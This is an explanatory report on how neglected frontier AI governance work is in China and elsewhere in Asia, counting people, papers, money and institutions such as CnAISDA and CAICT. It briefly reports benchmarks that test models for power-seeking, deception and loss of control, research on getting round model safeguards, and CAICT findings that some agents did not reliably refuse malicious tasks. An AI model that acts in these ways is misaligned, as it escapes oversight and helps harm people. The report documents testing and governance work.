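# How neglected is AI governance work in China and the rest of Asia?

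## What does it mean to call AI governance work in Asia neglected?

AI governance is the research, advice, rules and institutions meant to steer how companies and governments develop and use artificial intelligence. Part of it concerns frontier AI risk, the risk that the most advanced general-purpose AI will cause severe harm, for example through help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. People choosing which causes to fund or work on often call this work neglected in China and the rest of Asia, meaning that the problem receives few resources relative to its size. They treat neglectedness as a sign of how much one more person or dollar could do.

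### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The technical sense comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, devised a framework for comparing causes. A careers-advice organisation that helped to start the movement then made it quantitative, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The quantity of interest is the good that one extra unit of resources does. That is hard to estimate directly, so the framework splits it into three ratios, which the critical essay *Against neglectedness* writes out in words:

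$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person or dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra person or dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

Importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, or solvability, is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. 80,000 Hours estimates that doubling the resources might cut the damage by 10 to 100% where progress is easy, but by only 1% where it is slow. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources from adding one person. If *R* people already work on a problem, one more adds 1/*R*, so neglectedness depends only on how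 many people already work on it.

Small fields are attractive when returns diminish, because people take the best opportunities first and leave harder ones for those who come later. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of the workforce solves about the same additional share of the problem. *R* people then solve a share *p*(*R*) = *a* + *k* ln *R*, where *a* is a constant and *k* expresses tractability. The next person adds about *k*/*R*. Multiplying this by the problem's importance, *I*, gives the value of that person's work, *Ik*/*R*. Other things equal, meaning that two problems have the same *I* and *k*, an extra person's work is therefore worth ten times as much on the problem with a tenth of the workforce.

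They may not match, and the logarithm may be wrong too. *Against neglectedness* points out that the middle terms of the product cancel, so the result is the good done per extra person, whatever values those terms take. Splitting up the product helps only if somebody has estimated tractability separately. Diminishing returns are also a hypothesis about a particular field, and the essay describes problems where they hardly apply because nearly all the value comes from completing the last step. Eliminating an infectious disease is one example. An international agreement on dangerous AI could be another, since a partial agreement may restrain nobody. 80,000 Hours allows that returns might increase at very small scales. It also concedes that neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons; a field can be empty because the people who tried it found nothing that worked.

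80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a tenfold difference in resources, so a problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 and one with 1,000 scores 6. If money and staff give different scores, the lower one counts, so a problem with few staff but a very large budget is not considered neglected. Unless someone has done a comprehensive search, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million a year already goes to any problem, because obscure problems usually have somebody working on them whom outsiders have not heard of. An English-speaking analyst is rarely in a position to do that search for work published in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

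### Three different claims

"AI governance in Asia is neglected" can mean that few people in Asia work on frontier AI risk. Testing this would require counting the researchers, officials and company staff who do such work in China, Japan, India, South Korea, Singapore and elsewhere. The natural unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work or the same amount shared among part-timers. Papers and grants would help to check the count. One would then need to compare the total with that of a country such as the United States or Britain, and with the amount of frontier AI that companies in each country develop. Ten specialists may be plenty for a country with no advanced developers but would be very few for China.

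Others who call this work neglected mean that hardly anyone, in any country, works on coordination between China and the West. This covers research on possible agreements, common safety standards and track-two dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. Many of the people who do this work are in Washington, London or Oxford, so the relevant evidence is the staff lists of both Western and Chinese institutes, and the attendance and funding of dialogues. The number of safety researchers in Beijing is a separate measure, because the Chinese field could grow to thousands of people, all working on domestic questions, without adding anyone to work on coordination.

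Calling the work neglected can also mean that outsiders know little of what exists. Searching in Asian languages for institutions and papers that English-language surveys have missed would test this claim. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, gave early evidence for it in a February 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong about both*. He said that substantive discussion of AI safety and ethics was emerging in China, despite a widespread belief to the contrary, and cited a book from the research institute of the technology company Tencent that called for more awareness of safety.

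If foreigners miss much of what Chinese researchers do, then a foreigner's low count of Chinese researchers is weak evidence that they are few. The three problems also need different remedies. Making work that foreigners don't know about visible to them takes translators and people who read Chinese. Fixing a shortage of researchers in Asia takes training, jobs and supervisors there, and improving thin coordination takes people whom both sides trust. A donor who doesn't distinguish between these problems can easily fund the wrong remedy.

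### How the definition changes the answer

Suppose an official in Beijing drafts a rule requiring firms to label the pictures and text their AI systems generate. In the same city, a laboratory team tests whether a new model would give a beginner useful help in making a biological weapon, and the developer considers the results when deciding whether to release the model. Both are doing AI governance, but only the laboratory team is working on frontier AI risk.

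Whether AI governance work in China is neglected depends on which work is counted. A broad definition includes the officials who write labelling rules, their colleagues in other ministries, the compliance staff who carry out the rules at each company, and the law professors who write about them. By that definition, the field is large and not neglected. A definition limited to work on frontier AI risk excludes all of these people but includes laboratory teams that work on it. Whether there are five such teams or five hundred is an open question, and the number of labelling rules can't be used to answer it.

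Real policies are harder to sort than these two. China's first comprehensive rules for generative AI came into force in 2023 and require companies to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms with the authorities. Whether an assessor counts as working on frontier AI risk depends on what the assessment tests. The term "security assessment" doesn't settle this, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. China's AI governance framework 2.0, released in 2025, is easier to classify, because 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* describes it as acknowledging loss of human control and the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

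People who call the field neglected usually have the narrow definition in mind, even when they use the wide term. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, by 80,000 Hours, begins its case for the career with the growing interest in regulating AI and with policy that could reduce catastrophic risks from misaligned or uncontrollable systems. The two definitions can differ greatly in scope. In its China review, 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance, but it also recommends eight Chinese think tanks and university institutes that it says have thousands of members. Both statements can be true only if most of those members work on something else, or on a kind of AI governance that the guess leaves out.

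80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones (malaria compared with global health, for example), and that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. It is easy to break that rule with Asia by dividing the importance of preventing an AI catastrophe anywhere by the number of people working on it in Asia. If the problem is catastrophe anywhere, the count should also include researchers in London. Narrowing the problem to how Chinese companies handle dangerous models limits the count to people who can affect those companies, but it also limits the importance to the part of the risk that involves those companies.

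The labelling official's work may also help reduce frontier AI risk by accident, for instance by training inspectors who could later check for other dangers. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and usually leaves it out of the neglectedness score. It accounts for it under tractability instead, reasoning that extra direct work achieves less where other people, for their own reasons, have already tried many of the promising approaches. A Chinese regulator's work can therefore change how much a newcomer would add without changing the neglectedness score for frontier AI risk.

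### Where the claim came from

Much of the argument goes back to *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, a career guide by Todd and Tse (2018) that 80,000 Hours published on 28 February. They argued that China mattered to biosecurity, nuclear security, factory farming and AI, but few people in effective altruism knew much about the country, so they proposed "China specialist" as a priority career.

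The guide has since become 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, and its latest listed update is by Todd, from December 2023. In it, 80,000 Hours calls the intersection of China with AI safety, biological risk and foreign policy "particularly neglected". It proposes that the movement have at least ten people, about four of them working on AI, who have spent three years or more studying these topics or living in China. It sees knowledge, more than money, as the main constraint. It advises against broad outreach in China because a badly translated first message could stick for years and the government is often wary of non-governmental groups.

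One sentence in the guide makes the much stronger claim that no Chinese organisation explicitly works on long-term AI safety. The claim is still online but out of date, since 80,000 Hours' own career review now refers readers to Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which publish research on the safety of frontier systems.

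The guide doesn't support a general claim about Asia. Apart from China, 80,000 Hours considered only Russia and India as specialisms. It left India off the priority list because India seemed much less likely to lead in new technologies and its many English speakers could already fill part of the knowledge gap, though it called expertise on India under-explored. Extending the argument to Japan, South Korea or Singapore would require more evidence.

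Some people took the advice. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the group pursuing such careers had grown since 2018 and helped get two books on existential risk, *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, translated into Chinese.

The career review, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, followed on 9 February 2022. It put less emphasis on outsiders' ignorance and more on the small number of people working on coordination. 80,000 Hours says the review is based on "a shallow investigation", one grade below the guide's "medium-depth" label.

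Since then 80,000 Hours has rewritten large parts of the review. An earlier version cited a survey of 49 Chinese AI researchers as part of its evidence that interest in safety was growing in China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, ran the survey in early 2020. According to 80,000 Hours, 71% of the researchers thought concern about AI safety in China was moderate and 6% thought it significant. The current version drops the survey and instead cites the 2023 rules, the 2025 framework, a 2025 dialogue in Shanghai on risks such as misalignment, and the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Both versions conclude that the problem is "somewhat tractable".

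The lists of employers have also been updated. The list of think tanks is now dated 2026 instead of 2021, and the list of companies now includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team. A separate section on citizenship replaces the old division of careers by nationality. The update also removed a warning that is directly relevant to the number of people in Asia. It said that AI safety in China was at a fairly early stage, so someone unwilling to leave the country might struggle to find a suitable professor or mentor.

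The passage that argues for neglectedness has hardly changed. It still gives the estimate that, "as of 2021", only around 100 people work full-time on coordination between China and the West, and the note beneath it still relies on a staff count from October 2021. The review therefore now includes both evidence of growth from 2025 and a headcount from before ChatGPT. The staff count covers two organisations, the British Centre for the Governance of AI and the American Partnership on AI, and the estimate does not cover how many people in China or elsewhere in Asia work on frontier AI risk.

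## How much work is there, counted in people, papers and money?

The few counts of people in Asia who work on AI governance, or of the smaller number who work on frontier AI risk, are all incomplete, and most were made by people working in English. They have different errors, so comparing them gives a better idea of the field's size than relying on any one of them.

### People

80,000 Hours estimates that around 100 people work on coordination between China and the West. It reached this number by multiplying two guesses, that fewer than 1,000 people work in AI governance worldwide and that fewer than 10% of them work on coordination. Both guesses are upper bounds, so their product is too. 80,000 Hours first writes "less than 100 people" and only later "around 100".

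The 10% ceiling comes from the October 2021 staff count, in which three of 60 staff, affiliates and research fellows, or 5%, worked on China-related topics. If the 60 were a random sample of the field, the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 14%, or roughly 20 to 140 people in a field of 1,000. But they all came from two prominent Western organisations, and a person who studies Chinese AI policy may not be working on coordination. A count at a Chinese university would probably have produced a very different share. The estimate is therefore useful for little more than an order of magnitude in 2021.

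*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) comes closer to a census. It lists organisations, estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, and sorts them into technical safety research and non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. It estimates that there were roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs worldwide in September 2025, up from 300 and 100 in a similar 2022 estimate.

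His non-technical table has 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. Four of them are Chinese:

- the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, with 12 FTEs
- CnAISDA, with 10
- Concordia AI, with 8
- the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, with 5

Together they have 35 FTEs, or 7% of the total. The Centre for the Governance of AI alone has 40, and the European Union's AI Office has 50. The only Chinese entry in the technical table is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 of 629 FTEs, or about 1.6% (the printed total of 645 is out of date). Neither table includes an organisation from Japan, South Korea, India or Singapore.

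McAleese later raised the totals in the text of his post to 49 non-technical organisations and 500 FTEs but didn't update the table, so it doesn't show the four added organisations. Even if all 11 extra FTEs were Chinese, the Chinese share would only rise to 9%.

The way McAleese compiled the list matters more, because it probably favours groups that call themselves AI safety organisations and have a good English website. He found organisations with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results, and then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. For organisations with wider interests, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

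Readers reported errors in both directions. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed in the table. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs did work specifically relevant to the most advanced AI.

The Berkeley commenter also objected that the technical table omitted many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety, and linked to one in Beijing. McAleese replied that he had tried to find as many organisations as possible and asked for names to add. He also agreed that he had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out, for example, a university researcher who splits the week evenly between alignment and ordinary language-model research. The technical table in the revised post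 still has one Chinese group.

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), published more than a year before McAleese's post, identified 11 Chinese groups doing technical research on frontier safety. At least ten of them are missing from McAleese's table. The 11 include laboratories at Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and a team at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

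If each of the ten had 10 FTEs, the number he gives Yang's group, the Chinese total across both tables would rise from 45 to 145, and the Chinese share from 4% to 12%. This is only an illustration, and an equally careful search for missing Western groups would lower the share again. On the 80,000 Hours scale for neglectedness, a tenfold difference in resources changes the score by two points. A field of 45 people scores 8.7 and one of 145 scores 7.7, so missing two-thirds of the field would raise the score by one point.

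McAleese's count of zero for the rest of Asia is wrong. McAleese included British, American and European government bodies but not the AI safety institutes of Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which all existed by then.

The 10 FTEs for CnAISDA are doubtful for the opposite reason. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as a network of existing institutions with no independent agency behind it. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it had no dedicated staff or budget in October 2025. Removing it leaves 25 Chinese FTEs out of 479, or 5%. However, McAleese's count also leaves out the people who make up the network, who work at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions that appear in neither table.

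There appears to be no newer organisation-by-organisation count. McAleese found that the number of non-technical staff had been growing by about 30% a year. At that rate, the world total would be around 640 by autumn 2026, but the trend doesn't give the Asian share. Some of the recent growth is inside Chinese companies, where a search for AI safety organisations won't find it. In October 2026, for example, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance.

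Others would like to do the work but have no job doing it. *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says its author met many talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. It describes AI safety in China as more of a hobby outside poorly funded PhD places and a handful of posts. Counting in FTEs gives hobbyists little or no weight, which is right for measuring how much work gets done but doesn't show how many people would do more if somebody paid them.

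A second way to count people is to use the contributors' list in the *International AI Safety Report*. This series, which began after governments met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, summarises research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The list in the edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gives nearly everyone's institution. Of the 33 writers, not counting the chair, one works at an Asian institution. Kwan Yee Ng is at Concordia AI, which Ng describes in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise. Two of the 24 senior advisers are at Asian institutions, both at Tsinghua University.

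The expert advisory panel looks much less Western. Seven of the 29 countries listed as nominating members are in East, South or Southeast Asia: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates bring the total for all of Asia to 11. But governments nominate the panel's members, who give technical feedback on drafts that other people have written. A seat shows only that a government could find one qualified person, which is easy for a country the size of India.

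The list of writers is the better guide to who does this work for a living, but it is biased. The British and Canadian institutes that run the secretariat produce the report in English, and the writing team presumably grew out of their networks. The count also assigns writers to countries by employer, so a Chinese or Indian researcher at Oxford counts as British. The 18 companies that reviewed drafts include LG AI Research and Naver, both South Korean, but none of China's large developers.

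One writer in 33 is 3%, close to the 4% in McAleese's two tables. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people an English-language search misses are also less likely to be invited to write for an English-language report.

### Papers and published tests

Technical papers are easier to find than people. Concordia AI collected frontier safety papers and preprints released between April 2023 and May 2024 that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, they averaged six a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 a month for the next six.

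Concordia AI counted only papers on frontier models, chiefly large models and AI systems for scientific research, so it left out many safety papers on smaller models. This partly explains why it found so little work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside models, often using small ones.

To find the groups behind the papers, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors of each one, who are usually the senior researchers who guided the work. It listed a group if at least one member was among these authors on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, mostly in universities and mostly in Beijing or Shanghai, and they wrote a substantial portion of the papers. The previous list, from October 2023, had 13 groups. The list shrank because Concordia AI tightened its criteria, although the number of groups interested in safety grew. The relevant ByteDance researchers were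 in the United States, so the list includes some work done outside China.

These papers are hard to reconcile with McAleese's headcount. Fifteen papers a month is 180 a year. Even if a full-time researcher could write five a year, which would be remarkable, they would still require 36 people. Some of those would be foreign co-authors, but his table has only 10 technical FTEs for the whole of China. Most of the people missing from his count are probably university staff and students who write some safety papers alongside other work.

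The average of 15 is also more than two years old. ChinaTalk describes Chinese technical safety research as still growing, so today's output is probably higher. It also reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory is behind about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database. The count doesn't show China's share of the world's safety research, because Concordia AI did not apply the same rules to American or British papers. Concordia AI also didn't count papers from Japan, South Korea or India.

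Papers like these are a poor proxy for governance work. Many are about making a model forget something it has learned or getting round its safeguards. A team can publish ten such papers without anyone advising a ministry, drafting a standard or meeting a foreign counterpart, and an official who spends a year negotiating a technical standard may publish nothing. The number of papers can also grow without governance work growing at the same rate. While the monthly number of papers more than doubled, *The State of AI Safety in China* found influential industry associations setting up safety projects that dealt mainly with content and data security. Of eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two focused on frontier safety.

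The papers closest to governance produce tests. One benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory has more than 200 questions on harms such as chemical and biological misuse and cyberattacks. Another, from Tianjin University, tests language models for signs of power-seeking. A regulator or developer could use either to decide whether a model is fit for release, but a count of papers doesn't show whether anyone makes that decision and acts on it.

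Companies' published safety results give some idea of how much work is being done. According to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading AI firms reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. The American research firm SemiAnalysis counted models instead of firms and reached a much lower figure. It found a published safety result for 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine of the 31 had a result published at or before launch.

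These numbers, from The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, don't contradict Concordia AI's. A firm that publishes results for one model and none for fifty others counts as reporting in Concordia AI's tally, but adds fifty releases without published results to this one. The nine firms' 857 releases must also include many minor versions, which few developers anywhere would test separately.

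SemiAnalysis accepted almost any specific result, including results from tests for toxic language or privacy. Its more relevant finding for frontier AI risk is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. Companies may run such tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, although the leading ones have published safety reports for some of their major models.

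### Money

Nobody seems to have added up what China spends on AI safety research. The example that turns up in English-language discussions is small. In 2023 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, one of the main state funders of basic research, invited applications for six projects at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each, or 3 million yuan ($420,000) in total. Only two of the six research directions open to applicants were directly about safety: aligning large models with human values, and automated ways of evaluating generative models.

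That call for applications shows that the state was paying for some safety research, but gives almost no indication of the total. Larger sums pass through programmes that publish no breakdown. China's national technology programme for next-generation AI, for example, has paid for a project led by Renmin University on laws for trustworthy AI, which includes assessing AI safety risks. Seven institutions take part in the project. There are no official statistics on the programme's size. The largest institutions that do safety work, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also build AI models or have other duties, so even if someone collected their total budgets, the figures would vastly overstate the money for safety.

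ChinaTalk concludes that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", and that lack of funds holds the field back more than lack of concern. China has many rich potential donors. Its 539 billionaires are worth $2.2 trillion, and the 989 in the United States are worth $8.4 trillion, about four times as much. The gap in charitable giving is far wider. American charities received $557 billion in 2023, some 27 times the roughly $21 billion that Chinese charities received.

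Companies supplied 77% of the money given to Chinese charities in 2023. In the United States, individuals gave 67% and companies 7%. Health and education received more than 60% of Chinese donations, and scientific research of every kind received about 10%, or roughly $2 billion. ChinaTalk attributes this partly to the 2016 Charity Law, which puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party and steers donors towards causes the government already approves of. The Chinese system leaves little room for wealthy individuals to fund a new field around an unfashionable problem they consider important, as is common in Western AI safety.

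Foreign donors can't easily step in. Another 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese non-profits got 80 to 90% of their funding from abroad before the law, and the same share from inside China in the years after it.

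ChinaTalk's estimate of Western philanthropy for AI safety is imprecise, at $250 million to $600 million a year. As a rough check, dividing it by McAleese's total of about 1,100 FTEs gives $230,000 to $550,000 per person. That is a lot, especially since companies and governments, rather than donors, pay many of the people he counted. Some of the money no doubt goes to computing, advocacy and student grants. The upper figure would also make sense if the headcount missed many people in the West as well as in China.

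Some single gifts in the West are larger than any Chinese sum on record for this work. The AI developer Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an American advocacy group, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. That is nearly 50 times the six Chinese grants combined. The largest named individual donor to the group's political network gave $500,000, also more than all six combined. Both gifts went to advocacy and politics, so they should be counted when comparing governance work but not when comparing research budgets.

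The gap is likely to widen. ChinaTalk expects Western giving to go well beyond $1 billion by 2027, as AI companies go public and their employees become rich. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects the same increase but doubts that American AI policy can absorb it, because only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are in a position to spend the money. Tripling the funding would not immediately triple the work, so Western funding is a poor measure of how much more work the West is doing.

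Comparing philanthropy alone also exaggerates the difference between China and the West. Donors pay for much of the Western field, whereas in China the state and companies pay for nearly all of it, and nobody has measured how much they spend on safety. A fair comparison would count all spending, and might show a gap much smaller than 27 to one, though it might not if Chinese institutions spend most of their safety budgets on keeping forbidden content out of chatbots.

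Companies also spend money on AI governance outside research. More than 6,000 companies are on the Chinese government's list of approved AI products, and ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market of vendors who charge for help getting on it. Some of these vendors also sell testing and other safety services. Their income counts towards AI governance in the broad sense, but probably very little of it concerns frontier AI risk, because a company launching an ordinary chatbot needs help with the filing process and has no reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

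### Each measure and its likely error

| Measure | Date | Result | Likely error as a guide to work on frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working on China–Western coordination, worldwide (80,000 Hours) | 2021 | Under 100, a guess | Unclear: a product of two ceilings, but five years old |
| Chinese organisations in non-technical AI safety (McAleese) | September 2025 | 35 of 489 FTEs (7%) | Probably too low, although 10 of the 35 may not be separate staff |
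| Chinese groups in technical AI safety (McAleese) | September 2025 | 10 of 629 FTEs (1.6%) | Far too low: at least ten known groups are missing |
| Organisations in Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore (McAleese) | September 2025 | None | Too low: leaves out government institutes |
| Safety report writers at Asian institutions (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | 1 of 33 (3%) | Too low: English-language project run from Britain and Canada |
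| Safety report senior advisers at Asian institutions (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | 2 of 24 (8%) | Unclear: very small number of eminent people |
| Countries in East, South and Southeast Asia nominating panel members (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | 7 of 29 (24%) | Too high: one seat per country, whatever the size of its field |
| Chinese technical papers on frontier safety (*The State of AI Safety in China*) | Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 a month | Too low for technical work in 2026; too high if read as governance work |
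| Chinese models with a published safety result (The Indian Express) | 2021 to September 2026 | 31 of 857 (3.6%) | Too low for testing done, since private tests don't count; too high for frontier risks, since most kinds of safety test do |
| State grants in one Chinese funding call | 2023 | 3 million yuan (about $420,000) | Far too low as a total: a single small programme |
| Western philanthropy for AI safety (ChinaTalk) | 2026 | $250–600 million a year | Too low for all Western spending: leaves out governments and companies |

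## Which institutions in China work on AI risk?

The people missing from English-language counts probably work mostly in universities, state laboratories and ministry research institutes. The founding members of CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, include the main ones. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, sorts them by type:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
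- state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- government-affiliated think tanks: CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development) and CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology)

A standards committee, an institute serving the city of Beijing, the safety teams of AI companies and Concordia AI itself also do relevant work.

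### CnAISDA

The fullest account of the network is still a June 2025 study by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. They concluded that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China in international discussions of AI, and also to advise the government. It doesn't test models or impose requirements on Chinese developers. Because it is a coalition, the government didn't have to choose one institution as the national champion, and each member kept its own work and identity.

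CnAISDA had little organization of its own in 2025. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. China used a network that divides the work of an AI safety institute among existing institutions, as Canada, France and India also did. France and India didn't mention that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their networks, whereas the document CnAISDA presented at its launch in Paris calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

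Singer and colleagues found it credible that the government supported CnAISDA, but couldn't establish which department had given the support. They thought the government did so largely because it wanted to take part in the global discussion. They expected CnAISDA to matter mostly through its members, who gained standing from the launch and whom officials already listened to.

There is still no public sign that CnAISDA has gained staff or a domestic task. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. A year later it held a closed-door workshop at the same conference for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. Researchers at Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave the talks on safety tests and standards, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier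 AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), a news item from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The item describes CnAISDA as a collaborative network and a platform for dialogue with foreign institutes. It also says CnAISDA will continue to advance research on evaluating frontier AI, but the members can do that under their own names, as they do now.

### Ministry institutes and CAICT's benchmark

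CAICT and CCID both belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is also responsible for developing the industry. CCID's membership in the network is harder to explain than CAICT's. It provides research and technical services to the government, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues found little in its work that concerned AI specifically, and very little of it seems to concern frontier AI risk. They suggested that CCID might handle the network's administration, or argue for industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

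CAICT tests models through its AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched in April 2024 with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry consortium under the ministry's guidance. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), this year CAICT invites Chinese companies to register their models, runs the tests in June and July, and then issues certificates and publishes results. A company that expects to do badly can presumably choose not to register, so the results may make the industry look safer than it is.

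The original benchmark covered three kinds of safety:

- content safety
- adversarial safety, or how well a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards
- application safety

Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, added three more, which AI Safety in China sets out:

- frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
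- the safety of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and of the platforms they run on

One of the benchmark's six dimensions is explicitly about frontier AI risk, and the work on agents overlaps with it. However, CAICT has not carried out all the planned tests. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new framework, and by the spring CAICT hadn't said when it would test the full range of frontier risks. The registration notice that ChinAI describes includes coding models, AI smartphones and the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models. A company could get a certificate in any of these areas without anyone checking whether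 its model would help to make a weapon.

CAICT's most detailed earlier results are for coding models. In July 2025 it rated 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It judged the risk to be high for two, medium for nine, low for three and "controllable" for one. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Large cyberattacks are a frontier AI risk, so some of CAICT's testing already concerned such risks before it added a frontier category.

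CAICT's results are hard to use because it anonymizes most of them. For example, it reported that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. That could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, and a customer can't tell which model to avoid. On content security, the state's concern with what AI may say, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories.

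The same state-affiliated think tank published a general report on AI safety in late 2025. The think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank seems to be CAICT, which added loss of control to its benchmark about three months later. Even with that test, an institution that ranks the risk this low is unlikely to assign many staff to it.

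### Universities and state-backed laboratories

Tsinghua does the most policy work on frontier risk. Its Institute for AI International Governance advises on Chinese rules, analyses foreign ones and organises conferences. Its Center for International Security and Strategy has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. In early 2026, both hosted a track-two workshop with Concordia AI, Carnegie and two Oxford groups on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference, about preparing for crises caused by advanced AI. Tsinghua's computer scientists are also building safety benchmarks and ways to test frontier models automatically.

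Tsinghua is a state university. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents in China are generally party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national aims. The governance institute also works on many other subjects. In July 2026, for example, its news pages showed the report of the CnAISDA workshop next to one about United Nations rules for self-driving vehicles. Probably only a minority of its work concerns severe risks, but this includes some of the best-connected work in the country.

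Work at other universities is more scattered. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), by two research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai, summarises the international report for the centre. It spreads knowledge of frontier risk but adds no new research. According to AI Safety in China, two law scholars at Tongji University, also in Shanghai, proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI, with tiers that depend on a model's capabilities and how widely it could spread. They thought such models didn't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that.

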